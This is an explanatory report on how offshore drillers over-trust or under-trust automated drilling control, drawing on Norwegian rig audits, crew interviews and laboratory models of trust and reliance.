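# Operator Over-Trust and Under-Trust of Automated Control in Offshore Drilling and Other High-Risk Industries

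## Automated drilling and the operator's role

Software now runs many hazardous processes while a person watches and stands ready to step in. Ships hold their course this way, and offshore drilling rigs increasingly move pipe and control pressure the same way. The arrangement depends on the person judging the software correctly. Researchers call it over-trust when an operator expects too much of the system, stops checking it and misses the moment when it fails. Under-trust is expecting too little, which leads operators to switch the system off or ignore its warnings and so lose whatever protection it offered. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on the subject, opens with cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.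 In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

On a drilling rig, the driller has the operator's role. The mistakes a driller can make, and how serious they are, depend on the physics of the well.

### The well and its pressure window

A rig drills by rotating a bit at the end of the drill string, a long column of steel pipe. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, describes the main machines. The top drive, a motor that hangs in the derrick, turns the string and carries its weight. The drawworks, a large winch, raises and lowers the top drive and string. Sensors near the bit measure conditions in the well, including pressure. As the hole deepens, the crew lines it in sections with casing, which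 they cement in place. To replace a worn bit, they have to pull out the whole string, unscrewing it length by length, and then run it back in, which drillers call tripping.

Pumps push drilling mud down the inside of the string. The mud leaves through nozzles in the bit and carries the crushed rock back to the rig through the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the well. The column of mud also keeps the well under control by exerting more pressure than the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the oil, gas or water in porous rock. If the mud's pressure exceeds the fracture pressure, the rock cracks and mud escapes into it, a loss that the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill calls "lost returns". The crew therefore adjusts the mud's density to keep its pressure between the two limits. Both limits usually rise with depth (National Academy of Engineering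 and National Research Council, *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, 2012), so mud that is heavy enough for the bottom of a deep well may crack weaker rock higher up, which is one reason for the casing.

If the pressure in the well falls below the pore pressure, formation fluid flows in, which is called a kick. A crew that notices the kick early can close the well and circulate the fluid out. Otherwise, it may become a blowout, an uncontrolled flow to the surface. The last barrier is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can close around the drill string or cut through it. Well pressure depends on the movement of the string as well as the density of the drilling fluid. Lowering the string too fast increases the pressure (surge) and can fracture the rock, while raising it too fast reduces the pressure (swab) and can cause a kick.

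On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people, including the driller and assistant driller. In *Drillers' cognitive skills monitoring task*, Roberts, Flin and colleagues (2019) point to failures in the drill crew's situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will come next. The crew did not monitor the well adequately, misunderstood its state and strongly but wrongly expected it to be stable.

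### In the driller's cabin

The driller controls most of the equipment from a cabin overlooking the drill floor, working with an assistant driller and under a supervisor called the toolpusher. The Norwegian oil company Equinor interviewed drillers in early 2024 and observed them on four offshore rigs. Whitfield (2025) reports in *Equinor explores changes to driller's cabin design to boost performance* that the team found nine to twelve screens around the chair, where one driller remembered four. Each new system usually came with its own screen. Some screens stood in front of the blowout preventer's panel or the emergency buttons, and others were too far away to read. Drillers work twelve-hour shifts, and alarms, radios and administrative tasks compete for their attention throughout.

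The driller cannot see the bottom of the well and infers its state from readings such as pump pressure, torque, hook load, the flow of returning mud and the level in the mud tanks. A kick appears as a pattern across several of these readings, and the pattern may build slowly. The driller's two main choices are then to do a flow check, stopping the pumps to see whether the well still flows, or to shut the well in. Roberts and colleagues built a computer task based on this judgement. Five novices who tried it tended to respond to sudden changes and overlook gradual ones, and none made the correct decision at the correct time. In a pilot with 14 drilling personnel, participants took about 21 seconds on average to respond to a change on the screen, and most chose the right action in each scenario. The samples were small and nobody was working on a real well, but the results indicate that the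 skill lies in recognising slow patterns.

The readings can also be wrong. At an industry conference in August 2026, the drilling consultant John de Wardt cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the drilling data were inaccurate, including torque and mud-tank volumes. *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel* (Whitfield, 2026) reports his complaint that automated systems now use data of this quality.

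### What the software takes over

Automated drilling control (ADC) is software that runs parts of the drilling process while the driller supervises. It usually comes as a set of functions, and a rig may have only some of them.

Automatic tripping coordinates the hoisting and pipe-handling machines and keeps the string below the speed at which surge or swab would become dangerous. Drilling Contractor reports that it cut the work on one semisubmersible rig from 18 button clicks by two operators to three confirmations by one. Welmer, in *Automation and predictive intelligence can now help drillers make faster decisions*, describes a long horizontal well in the Norwegian Troll field where the string moved at an average of 830 metres an hour, 96% of the limit the software had calculated. Welmer is chief technology officer of Sekal, which supplies the software, and presents the figure as a success.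 Running that close to the limit also left the crew little margin if the calculation was wrong.

Other functions control the bit while it is cutting. The software adjusts the drawworks to keep a steady weight on the bit, even as the hoisting line stretches under load and a floating rig heaves with the sea. A long drill string can also twist like a spring. When the bit sticks, the top drive keeps turning and winds up the string until the bit breaks free and spins too fast. The software damps this cycle, which wears out the equipment, by adjusting the top drive's speed and torque.

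Managed pressure drilling (MPD) uses valves and pumps to hold the well pressure within a much narrower range than mud density alone can achieve. This makes it possible to drill wells where the pore pressure and fracture pressure are so close together that there is little room for error. The valves cannot react fast enough to offset the pressure changes caused by moving the drill string too quickly. They also depend on their sensors. Ottermo and colleagues describe a sensor failure on the rig Mærsk Gallant that caused an automatically controlled valve to open too far, and the well pressure kept dropping until the drilling team understood what was happening.

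To detect kicks early, the software compares measurements with a running simulation of the well and raises a warning when the two diverge. A similar simulation can feed an advisory screen in the cabin or a team on land. Land-based centres have followed wells in real time since the 2000s, and in a 2025 Equinor campaign a remote operations team monitored the automated rig control. Drillers can ignore advice they distrust, but if they distrust a system in direct control, they have to intervene to stop it.

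### Automatic and autonomous systems

The simplest automation carries out a fixed schedule, such as a planned sequence of tripping speeds, whatever happens in the well. More adaptive systems recalculate their limits as conditions change, but people still set their tasks and write their rules. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), by researchers at the Norwegian institute NORCE, defines automation as the ability to control a system and reserves "autonomy" for systems that can also respond to unexpected situations.

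Their own design shows what this involves. The software has to choose a series of actions, A, that will bring the well to the end of its current section in the shortest expected time:

T(A) = Σ t(a) + Σ P(e) × m(e)

The first sum adds up the time t(a) that each action takes. The second adds up the expected delay from incidents such as a stuck pipe, each of which has a probability P(e) and takes a time m(e) to fix. Suppose that a fast plan takes 10 hours and carries a 20% risk of a 24-hour delay, while a slower plan takes 12 hours and carries a 5% risk of the same delay. The expected times are 14.8 and 13.2 hours, so the slower plan is better. In practice, the software has to estimate the state of the well, because most measurements come from the surface. It accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates and chooses more cautious actions when conditions deteriorate.

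The driller remains the fallback in this design. If the software cannot recover from a fault, it puts the rig into a temporary safe state so that the driller can take over, though the NORCE researchers accept that the driller's awareness of the situation may be very low at that point. They also left out tripping, MPD and well-control situations, so the system was not built to handle a kick. More generally, de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues hold in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems* that an autonomous system can work with human operators and still have the authority to make and execute decisions.

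*Transocean Automates Six Floaters* (Pai, 2019) reports that the drilling contractor Transocean put ADC on the rig Transocean Enabler in 2017 and agreed to install it on five more. Ottermo and colleagues, whose Norwegian original dates from 2021, still wrote of "a few rigs". In an undated post, the research centre DigiWells expected every floating rig on the Norwegian shelf to have such a system by the end of the year in which it was written, and reported that the related advisory software had served more than 1,000 wells over about a decade. Both claims come from the developers, and the first is a forecast. Norway is also unusual, and its floaters are a small part of the 693 offshore rigs that *Top 10 offshore drillers* (Edralin, 2026) counts worldwide. MPD is more widespread geographically. S&P Global reports a significant rise in demand for rigs that can do it, particularly in Southeast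 Asia, and Offshore Engineer's *Jackup Rig News* lists a new contract off Brazil in May 2026.

Autonomous drilling in NORCE's sense has barely moved beyond demonstrations. DigiWells reports 500 metres drilled autonomously on a full-scale rig. Suppliers also describe some commercial products as autonomous. Halliburton and Sekal announced what they claimed was the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system (one that works while the bit is cutting), and Halliburton described its steering component as autonomous (*Halliburton, Sekal partner on automated on-bottom drilling system*, Offshore, 2025). At the 2026 conference, Ryan Carroll of the service company SLB spoke of "domain autonomy", in which separate systems handle steering, well placement or vibration and coordinate when needed, but no single system controls the whole well. For most drillers in 2026, the practical question is therefore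 how to supervise several automatic functions at once, often from different suppliers.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the system in control or acting on its output. In their model, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the system and operators' confidence in their own skill can all interfere with this process.

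Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability and under-trust falls short of it, so high trust in a very capable system is not an error. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions, and it is high when, for example, a driller trusts the tripping limits but doubts the kick warnings from the same supplier.

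Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define the usual terms for how people behave towards automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions; the term does not imply bad intent. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. In drilling, according to Drilling Contractor (2024), people are left to make small manual adjustments that compensate for poor integration between systems, and to handle the rare, complex problems that nobody could automate.

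Companies try to govern automated drilling with oversight rules that set out who watches the system, what they check and when they must intervene. For example, one condition for using ADC is that nobody is on the drill floor.

Rules of this kind are one reason why drillers' reliance on automation does not always match their trust in it. Ottermo and colleagues describe a tripping function that repeatedly applies and releases a speed limit to protect the well pressure, which drillers can feel as jerks in the string. Some drillers find this acceptable, and others would rather have full control themselves. If a driller who prefers full control worked on a rig whose procedures require automatic tripping, the rig's log would record steady reliance, even though the driller's trust was low and the use was hardly voluntary in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Conversely, a driller may trust ADC fully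 but be unable to run it because the crew is working with wired pipe, which has a built-in data cable and requires people on the drill floor.

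## Trust and distrust on Norwegian drilling rigs

Few researchers have asked drilling crews why they use or don't use automatic functions, and a rig's log can show only when they used them. Researchers on two Norwegian projects interviewed crews, and Norway's offshore safety regulator held its own interviews when it audited two rigs in 2021 and 2022. The researchers heard about one crew that questioned a new system too little, and about others that switched off systems they could have used. The auditors found that contracts, speed targets and poor training also influenced when crews used the automation.

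### What crews and developers told researchers

Sætren's doctoral thesis, *Safety during changes* (2016), follows the development and introduction of a new automated drilling technology on one offshore installation. Over four years, Sætren and her colleagues held 43 interviews, ran two surveys and observed the work offshore and onshore. The first part of the analysis drew on 23 interviews with people who were introducing the technology or working with it.

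The project had succeeded by the usual measure of organisational change, because the crew accepted the technology. Sætren also judged it by the theory of high-reliability organisations, which have considerably fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. According to the theory, this is due to habits such as constantly looking for signs of failure and resisting simple explanations. By this standard, the crew trusted too much, because they saw little risk in the change and asked few questions about it. Sætren concluded that this unquestioning culture contributed to a serious incident on the installation.

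The crew's trust rested partly on their general trust in management, according to *A Study of a Technological Development Process* by Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann. Before the technology arrived, crew members also said that the company had trained and informed them properly, because the developers understood their skills and daily work. The researchers tested this belief by interviewing seven people on the development side, from the customer, the main contractor and the main subcontractor. They found that the crew were mistaken, as the developers had done too little analysis of the users and their tasks and did not really understand who they were designing for. This was part of why users later made mistakes with the equipment and knew too little about its risks.

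This differs somewhat from over-trust in the sense of trusting a system beyond its ability. The researchers kept the technical details confidential to protect their informants, so an outsider cannot compare the crew's trust with the system's reliability. Much of the trust was also in managers and in the process of change. A driller may watch a machine carefully and still assume that somebody on land has checked it. Sætren and colleagues are also cautious about causation, writing that the lack of questioning caused the incident "at least to some extent".

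Sætren's thesis also criticises the standard theories of change management, which focus on making people willing to change and often treat resistance as an obstacle. A high-risk organisation needs some trained scepticism, so removing all resistance to a new system may also remove a safeguard.

For *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) interviewed 27 professionals connected with two drilling projects, which involved decision support, semi-automated systems and, in one case, robots on the drill floor. The interviewees included people working for the oil company, the rig, suppliers and service companies, as well as specialists in human factors (how people and equipment work together). Interviewees described crews switching off automated systems that were fully adequate for the operation. Holen and colleagues suggest this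 may indicate low understanding of the systems or low confidence in them. Several interviewees said it was hard to know what a system was doing or how it calculated its results, and that crews had left systems unused for this reason. In an earlier project, a drilling crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot, and the company sent it back to land.

Poor understanding also caused trouble when the automation was on. If a system reached its operating limits, it switched itself off, leaving the operator to decide what to do without a clear picture of the situation. Crew members had little experience of this, so they wanted simulator training for it. But some supplier staff thought that robots made training unnecessary, and crew rotations sometimes meant that untrained people used the systems offshore.

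The evidence for under-trust is also limited because it relies on interviewees' judgement of whether a system was "adequate", and a supplier and a driller might disagree about that. Holen and colleagues also give no count of how often crews switched systems off. They do describe some good practice. One supplier built a full-scale test facility where crews could practise taking over manually, and one project sent a team to the rigs to find out how crews used and understood the system. The interviews were part of a larger project for the regulator. From that project, Johnsen, Holen and colleagues concluded in *Automation and autonomous systems* (2021) that automation had generally worked where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users.

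### Two rigs under audit

The regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), audited two rigs drilling for Equinor. Its auditors interviewed staff, read documents and watched demonstrations of the technology to look for breaches of the regulations, which they call nonconformities.

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) covers Transocean Enabler, a floating rig that was using ADC on the Johan Castberg field. The auditors held 13 interviews in October 2021 and identified six nonconformities. Automatic mode was the default on the rig, and some interviewees said that the threshold for taking manual control or choosing to do an operation manually was high. Most people on board were unaware that switching between the two modes carried its own risks, and the rig's procedures and risk analyses largely omitted them.

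The crew worked under considerable time pressure. Managers showed the auditors 28 "micro-KPIs", performance targets that timed operations and parts of operations in minutes and seconds. Progress against the targets was reviewed at daily meetings on board. Both the crew and their supervisors said that the targets created excessive pressure and affected safe working. The crew also ran so many operations in parallel to stay ahead of schedule that the auditors thought it could reduce vigilance in the main operation.

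Operators could sit in the control chair for three to six hours at a time, and occasionally for the whole shift. Transocean had set no limit on session length. Operators and their supervisors decided when a break was necessary, but whether an operator got one depended partly on having a competent person to take over. Interviewees said the long sessions were mentally straining and could affect their vigilance while using ADC.

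Between the installation of ADC and the audit, the rig received about 300 software updates, fixes and improvements. Transocean had mostly assessed the internal risk of each change, and its documents did not make clear how it had handled the risks to the drilling operation. A driller who has learned when a function tends to fail may also be wrong about it after the next update, and will not know this unless somebody explains what has changed.

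The rig's local procedure for ADC also left out the early kick detection system and a new digital record of the drill string's length. The crew used this record alongside their old spreadsheet, although nobody was clearly responsible for it. Transocean could not show that it had analysed the alarms either when it introduced ADC or during normal operation. The auditors did credit the companies with holding workshops early in the design phase where operating staff could influence the user interface.

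Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) describes a crew that switched to manual control much more readily. KCA Deutag operated Askepott, a jack-up rig, which stands on legs on the seabed. Its automation system, Novos, supplied by NOV, worked alongside an older drilling control system, Cyberbase. In 14 interviews, mostly in March 2022, supervisors and operators said that they turned to manual mode when they doubted whether the system was working as intended. They also changed mode when the system was not performing well enough to meet their targets. As a result, they switched back and forth frequently. Awareness of the risks of switching was limited on this rig as well, and the risk assessments did not cover them.

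The crew had many reasons to doubt Novos. It produced error messages and unexpected actions that were difficult to understand, and it could be hard to find out why it had stopped. To set it up, operators had to enter parameters in both systems, which sometimes presented the same information, such as the weight on the bit, in different ways. Novos was meant to improve situation awareness, but operators felt that it distanced them from what was happening in the well. Some said they were losing their "feel" for the well, or that it was harder to "remember" it when they were mostly monitoring. Kristian Solheim Teigen, who led both audits, said at an industry conference that people who have used advanced automation for a while sometimes describe the same loss (Whiteside, 2023, *Driller engagement, feedback essential in human-centered approach to automation design*).

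Alarms did little to help the crew monitor the system. The auditors saw a large number of active alarms in Novos that nobody had acknowledged for a long time. In KCA Deutag's annual analysis, the number of such standing alarms exceeded the company's limit, even though the analysis did not cover every system in the cabin. Applications that other suppliers had added to Novos could not trigger its alarms. If one of them detected a problem, the driller depended on a phone call from the onshore operations centre.

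Most of the written instructions for Novos were checklists for setting it up. They did not describe what the operator should monitor or control once it was running, even though the companies expected the crew to watch the system and intervene when necessary. KCA Deutag had recognised drillers' workload as a risk that could lead to mistakes and listed measures to deal with it. It then cancelled two of them, an analysis of human factors and a measure on changing from automatic to manual mode. The crew was frequently making that change when the auditors arrived.

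The audits do not show that the crew of Enabler trusted automation too much or that the crew of Askepott trusted it too little. The auditors did not measure trust, count mode changes or test how often the automatic functions were wrong, and nothing in their reports shows that trust or distrust caused an accident. The two rigs also had different software, and Novos was incomplete. Switching to manual when in doubt may therefore have been a sensible response to a poor system, and the crew of Enabler may have stayed in automatic mode because the functions worked well. The audits more firmly support the conclusion that neither company had properly assessed the risks of changing mode, so a driller who was right to distrust the system could still get into trouble when switching it off.

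### Contracts, targets, training and design

The audits are better evidence about the pressures that affect drillers' reliance on automation, regardless of their attitude to it. On Enabler, Equinor's contract required Transocean to install and use ADC. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway notes that Equinor also measured Transocean's performance partly by its speed and its efficient use of ADC. Drillers there had a reason to stay in automatic mode even if they doubted it. Equinor had not done its own checks that Transocean was managing the operational risks.

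On Askepott, performance targets had the opposite effect, because Novos sometimes fell short of them. A driller who trusts the software completely to keep the well safe may still switch it off to meet the crew's target. Whether speed targets encourage or discourage reliance therefore depends on whether the software is faster than the driller. Switching it off can be dangerous if the software is slow for a good reason. Automatic tripping, for example, limits the speed of the string to protect the well pressure, so a driller who goes to manual to save time may lose that protection. The auditors do not report which functions the crew of Askepott found too slow.

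According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, Equinor also wrote Novos into its contracts before it had qualified the system, that is, shown that it met its requirements under realistic conditions. The contracts were with Odfjell and Transocean in 2018, Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020. Equinor had planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile rigs before installing it more widely. It never did these evaluations, and at least eight facilities adopted the system. Crews had to find out while drilling where Novos was reliable, though proper trials could have given them some evidence beforehand.

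The type of contract can also affect how well a system suits its users. One of the two projects that Holen and colleagues studied had a flexible budget and involved users early. Its participants thought the lack of a fixed price was important because new user needs kept emerging. Human-factors specialists said that projects often bring them in only for the last 10% of the work, when it is too late to change the basic design. Training may then be the only thing left to improve, and it cannot fully make up for a confusing system.

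Training was poor on both rigs. On Askepott, the crew took courses while Novos was still unfinished, and the material did not match what they later found on the rig. They relied on online help from trainers to set it up, and long periods could pass between uses. Drillers who are unsure how to set up a function may well leave it off, even if they believe it works. On Enabler, people who joined after the installation received little practical training, and Transocean had no system-specific requirements for temporary staff. Permanent employees had to take over the more demanding jobs, which added to their workload. Inexperience could also keep drillers in automatic mode if they doubt their ability to do the job manually.

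The design of the controls also matters. In several operating modes on Askepott, it was difficult to return to automatic control after Novos or the pipe-handling automation failed. A crew might therefore continue manually long after a brief fault, even if they would have preferred automatic control.

### Near misses that go unreported

To judge a system well, drillers need to know how often it fails and how often it helps, but the industry collects this information badly. Ottermo and colleagues asked Norwegian companies which problems with automated systems they report, and found that downtime is reported most systematically. Interviewees said they rarely or never report some other problems, such as people entering wrong values, confusing units or misplacing decimal points. Crews also override functions, or decide not to use them, because they tend to cause stoppages and error messages. Companies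 often consider this improper use, which gives crews little reason to mention it. Overriding or not using functions can also remove safety barriers built into the software.

Even when a driller reports something, there may be no response. Some rigs have a recorder that saves commands, screens and alarms throughout the operation, with a button for the driller to press when something seems wrong. Pressing it emails the responsible staff, who normally follow up, though no formal rule requires them to. At the conference where Teigen spoke, Grace Fosdick of the drilling contractor Nabors said that one of drillers' main complaints is that nothing happens with their feedback. Whiteside reports that she advised companies to always tell drillers what they have done with their feedback.

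One driller's experience is not enough to judge how reliable a function is. Suppose that a function makes a serious error once in every 1,000 operations, and that each driller uses it 200 times. About 82% of drillers (0.999²⁰⁰) would see no errors and so would have no evidence that the function ever fails. The other 18% would see at least one, which suggests a failure rate at least five times the true one. If ten drillers pooled their records, the probability of seeing no errors in their 2,000 operations would be about 14%. Without shared records, the same function can lead some drillers to trust it too much and others too little.

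The existing records also include stoppages, because they cost money, but often omit harmless errors, so drillers may not learn about errors that could be dangerous in other circumstances. The system's successes can be just as hard to see. Suppliers record interventions, in which the automation prevented an incident or a deviation from normal operation, and send these records to the oil company every day. One supplier told Ottermo and colleagues that it had registered up to 300 interventions between January and April 2021. If the information does not get back to the cabin, the driller may notice only that the software has interrupted the work, without knowing whether the interruption was necessary.

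Holen and colleagues found no established system in the petroleum industry for collecting and analysing minor incidents with automation. Ottermo and colleagues add that companies have no standard form of reporting to help them share what they know. They would like the software to do more of the reporting, partly because interviewees worried that extra paperwork would distract drillers. They also say that automatic reporting might leave people understanding the systems less well or trusting them too much.

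### After the audits

In response to the Enabler audit, Equinor told the regulator that it had taken steps to follow up the problems with every rig owner it had under contract. The auditors did not examine these steps when they visited Askepott because Equinor was still implementing them.

The disagreement over Novos lasted much longer. After the Askepott audit, the regulator ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using the system. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) reports that the two sides held three follow-up meetings in 2023, and that the regulator later asked Equinor several times to clarify its criteria. The regulator then discovered that Equinor had installed or planned to install Novos on various other mobile rigs. In September 2025, Equinor explained that it had kept Novos at the stage it calls "ready for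 first use", so the qualification had not changed since the audit. The regulator called the use of Novos on additional facilities a serious breach of the regulations. On 19 December 2025, it ordered Equinor to show that Novos could meet the requirements before adopting it on any more facilities, with a deadline of 1 June 2026.

Equinor still classed Novos as ready for first use, but another oil company, Vår Energi, trusted it more. When Havtil audited Vår Energi in late 2025, the company said that it regarded Novos and Sekal's DrillTronics software as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' own assessments and on good experiences elsewhere, and decided that it did not need to qualify them. Vår Energi's view is only as reliable as the industry's records, which miss many of the problems that crews work around. A company can therefore over-trust a system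 for the same reason as a driller, and its decision affects every crew that has to use the system.

Alarm problems also continued. In 2024, Havtil found that KCA Deutag had no operational requirements for its alarm systems and no programme for following up the alarm load on any installation where it was the drilling contractor. The finding came from a series of audits covering 42 drillers' cabins and ten contractors, including the cabins on Enabler and Askepott. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026), which summarises the series, reports that only 24% of the cabins used a tool to analyse how many alarms the driller or assistant driller had to handle, so the two audited rigs were not unusual. Where a cabin had other systems with their own alarms, nobody had a tool to analyse those. Embergsrud also points out that the recommended alarm limits come from onshore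 process plants and may not suit a driller's cabin, but the companies had not investigated what would suit it better.

Equinor's work on the cabins, done with the certification company DNV and the design firm EGGS, is a more practical response to some of these problems. Gabrielsen and Fernander (2025), in *One day I woke up, and the drillers control cabin was full*, report that the team met nine drillers and five assistant drillers on its rig visits. One cabin had three screens in front of the emergency exit. They blame the clutter on suppliers who develop their products separately, and on companies that modify cabins without considering everything the driller needs. Their proposed cabin has fewer screens, shared between systems, and shows only the information needed for the current operation. It also lets the driller change position during a long shift. The team has written a best-practice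 guide with checklists for companies that are changing a cabin. These proposals would address the split displays on Askepott and some of the strain of long hours in the chair, but they are still design concepts. Gabrielsen and Fernander present no trial of whether such a cabin helps drillers make better decisions about when to use the automation.

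## How operators decide when to rely on automation

Researchers cannot easily use audits and interviews to separate a driller's trust in automation from the influence of contracts, targets and software updates. In a laboratory, they can make a machine fail at a chosen moment and ask people how much they trust it before and after. These experiments, many of which used a simulated pasteurisation plant, have produced a fairly precise account of how trust leads operators to rely on automation. Field studies of rail signallers and ship's officers support parts of that account and complicate others.

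### The pasteurisation experiments

The plant is a computer simulation in which the operator heats juice or milk enough to make it safe by adjusting a feedstock pump, a steam pump and a heater. The liquid burns if it gets too hot and has to go through the plant again if it stays too cool. The operator can run the plant by hand, leave it to automatic controllers or combine the two. Manual control takes some skill because changes take time to take effect.

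In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray varied how well an automatic pump worked and asked people to rate their trust in it. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. People used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

John Lee and Neville Moray tracked trust from trial to trial in a 1992 experiment in which faults affected a pump. Gao and Lee (2006) summarise the results in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. After a fault appeared, trust declined over time rather than collapsing at once. It recovered gradually once the fault had gone, but did not return fully to its earlier level. Trust depended on the size of the current fault and how well the plant was running, as well as on recent faults, recent performance and earlier trust.

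Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) reproduced some of Muir and Moray's early findings but not others. Lee rebuilt their simulated plant and repeated their tasks with students. Trust again grew with use, and trust lost after a fault returned with error-free running. But Muir and Moray found that trust starts from faith, the belief that the machine will handle new situations, whereas Lee's participants based their trust on dependability from the start. The faults also had a relatively small effect on their trust.

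### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automation still has to decide whether manual control would be any better. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four pasteurisation experiments in which people rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. Lee and Moray published an article on trust and self-confidence in 1994. They found that the use of automatic control followed the difference between the two ratings:

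P = T − SC

T is trust, SC is self-confidence in manual control, and P is the operator's preference for the automation. The operator tends to leave the automation on when P is positive and to take over when P is negative. The operator's previous choice and bias towards one kind of control also affect the decision.

The relation is not a straight line. People seldom used the automation for only part of a trial, so a small change in P near zero could move them from one kind of control to the other. An S-shaped curve describes this better:

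Probability of automatic control = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − b)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is and b shifts it left or right. Gao and Lee fitted the curve to their own simulation of the task and obtained k = 5.13 and b = −0.09. The negative b means a slight bias towards the automation, so an operator whose trust in it equals their self-confidence would choose it about 61% of the time.

Suppose a driller rates trust in automatic tripping at 0.7 and confidence in tripping by hand at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference, P, is 0.2, which gives an 82% probability of using the automation. These ratings are invented and the curve comes from a juice plant, so the results are only an illustration. If a fault cuts trust to 0.4, P falls to −0.1 and the probability to 49%. A temporary driller who has never tripped pipe by hand on this rig might have the same trust of 0.4 but self-confidence of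 only 0.1. P is then 0.3, and the probability is 88%. The temporary driller trusts the software no more than the first driller does after the fault, but is far more likely to use it.

Operators can therefore make bad decisions even when their trust is well calibrated. A driller may judge the software's ability correctly and still switch it off when he shouldn't, because he overestimates his own skill. When crews leave a working system unused, as some did on the Norwegian rigs, they may have too little trust in the system or too much confidence in manual control, and better software would address only the lack of trust.

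People seem to treat human colleagues much as they treat automation. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared automation with human partners in two simulated process control experiments. In the first, trust and handing over tasks were related in the same way for both kinds of partner, but less strongly when the partner was human.

### Why operators switch late

The formula describes a single moment. Gao and Lee turned it into a model that runs through time, in which each decision affects what the operator sees next. At every step, the operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is, and trust then moves part of the way towards that belief:

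New trust = (1 − r) × old trust + r × current belief + random variation

Self-confidence changes in the same way, based on the operator's belief about manual control. The rate r lies between 0 and 1, and trust changes slowly when r is low. Gao and Lee used 0.5, which had fitted an earlier study. They also added a threshold, so that an operator using the automation takes over only when P falls below −0.27 and hands control back only when P rises above +0.27. Without the threshold, the simulated operators kept switching between automatic and manual control, which real participants did not do.

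A simple case, again with invented abilities, shows how the delay arises. Suppose the automation's real ability is 0.9 and the operator's is 0.6, and the operator knows both, so P starts at 0.3. A fault then cuts the automation's ability to 0.3. Manual control is now better by 0.3, and the operator should take over at once. With r at 0.5 and no random variation, P moves halfway to −0.3 at each step, through 0, −0.15, −0.23 and −0.26, and crosses the threshold at the fifth step, when it reaches −0.28. If the fault is then repaired, P climbs back in the same way and again takes five steps to cross the threshold. The operator, who has no bias for or against the automation, therefore over-relies on it for a while after it fails and under-relies on it for a while after it recovers.

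The example assumes that the operator sees the automation's real ability immediately. With a less informative display, the operator's belief about that ability lags behind. In the experiment that Gao and Lee modelled, some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and others heard meaningless noise. In the best-fitting model, the gap between belief and reality shrank by half at each step for the first group, but by only a tenth for the second.

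Operators can take much longer to return to automatic control if they can observe the automation only while using it. Gao and Lee distinguish such systems from those that operators can observe even when not relying on them, such as a radar display. In their simulation, a fault reduced reliance on both kinds in the same way. After the repair, operators returned more readily to systems they could observe without using, because they could see that these were working again. Once they had switched off the other kind, they could not see evidence that might have persuaded them to switch it back on.

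A driller who doubts kick detection software can still check it by comparing its warnings with what the well does. Automatic tripping is harder to judge without using it, so a driller who turns it off after a bad experience doesn't learn whether the next update fixed the fault. The same problem applies to manual skill. A driller who always trips pipe automatically gets no new evidence about his own ability, and may keep the self-confidence he had years ago.

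The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how 24 people used the automation in the four conditions of the experiment. This figure overstates the support for the model, because Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data. They also accept that a single number is a crude measure of what a complex system can do, and that many systems offer more than a choice between "automatic" and "manual". The evidence for inertia is stronger, because several studies had found it before the model existed.

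### When one error costs a lot of trust

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Later reviews also note that small errors can greatly reduce trust, and that people become less sensitive to additional error as errors get larger. An error on an easy task is especially likely to reduce trust greatly, because the operator can recognize it and knows that a person would have got the task right. On a hard task, the operator may not notice the error, or may think that anybody could have made it.

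An error on an easy task can give an operator strong evidence that a system is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden fault, such as a badly calibrated sensor. A sound system gets an easy task wrong once in 1,000 attempts, and a faulty one once in ten. After a single error on the easy task, the probability of a hidden fault rises from 10% to 92%. On a hard task, where a sound system fails once in five attempts and a faulty one twice in five, a single error raises it only to 18%. A driller who loses most of his trust after the easy error is being reasonable, even if the error did no harm, because the same sensor may feed a calculation that protects the well.

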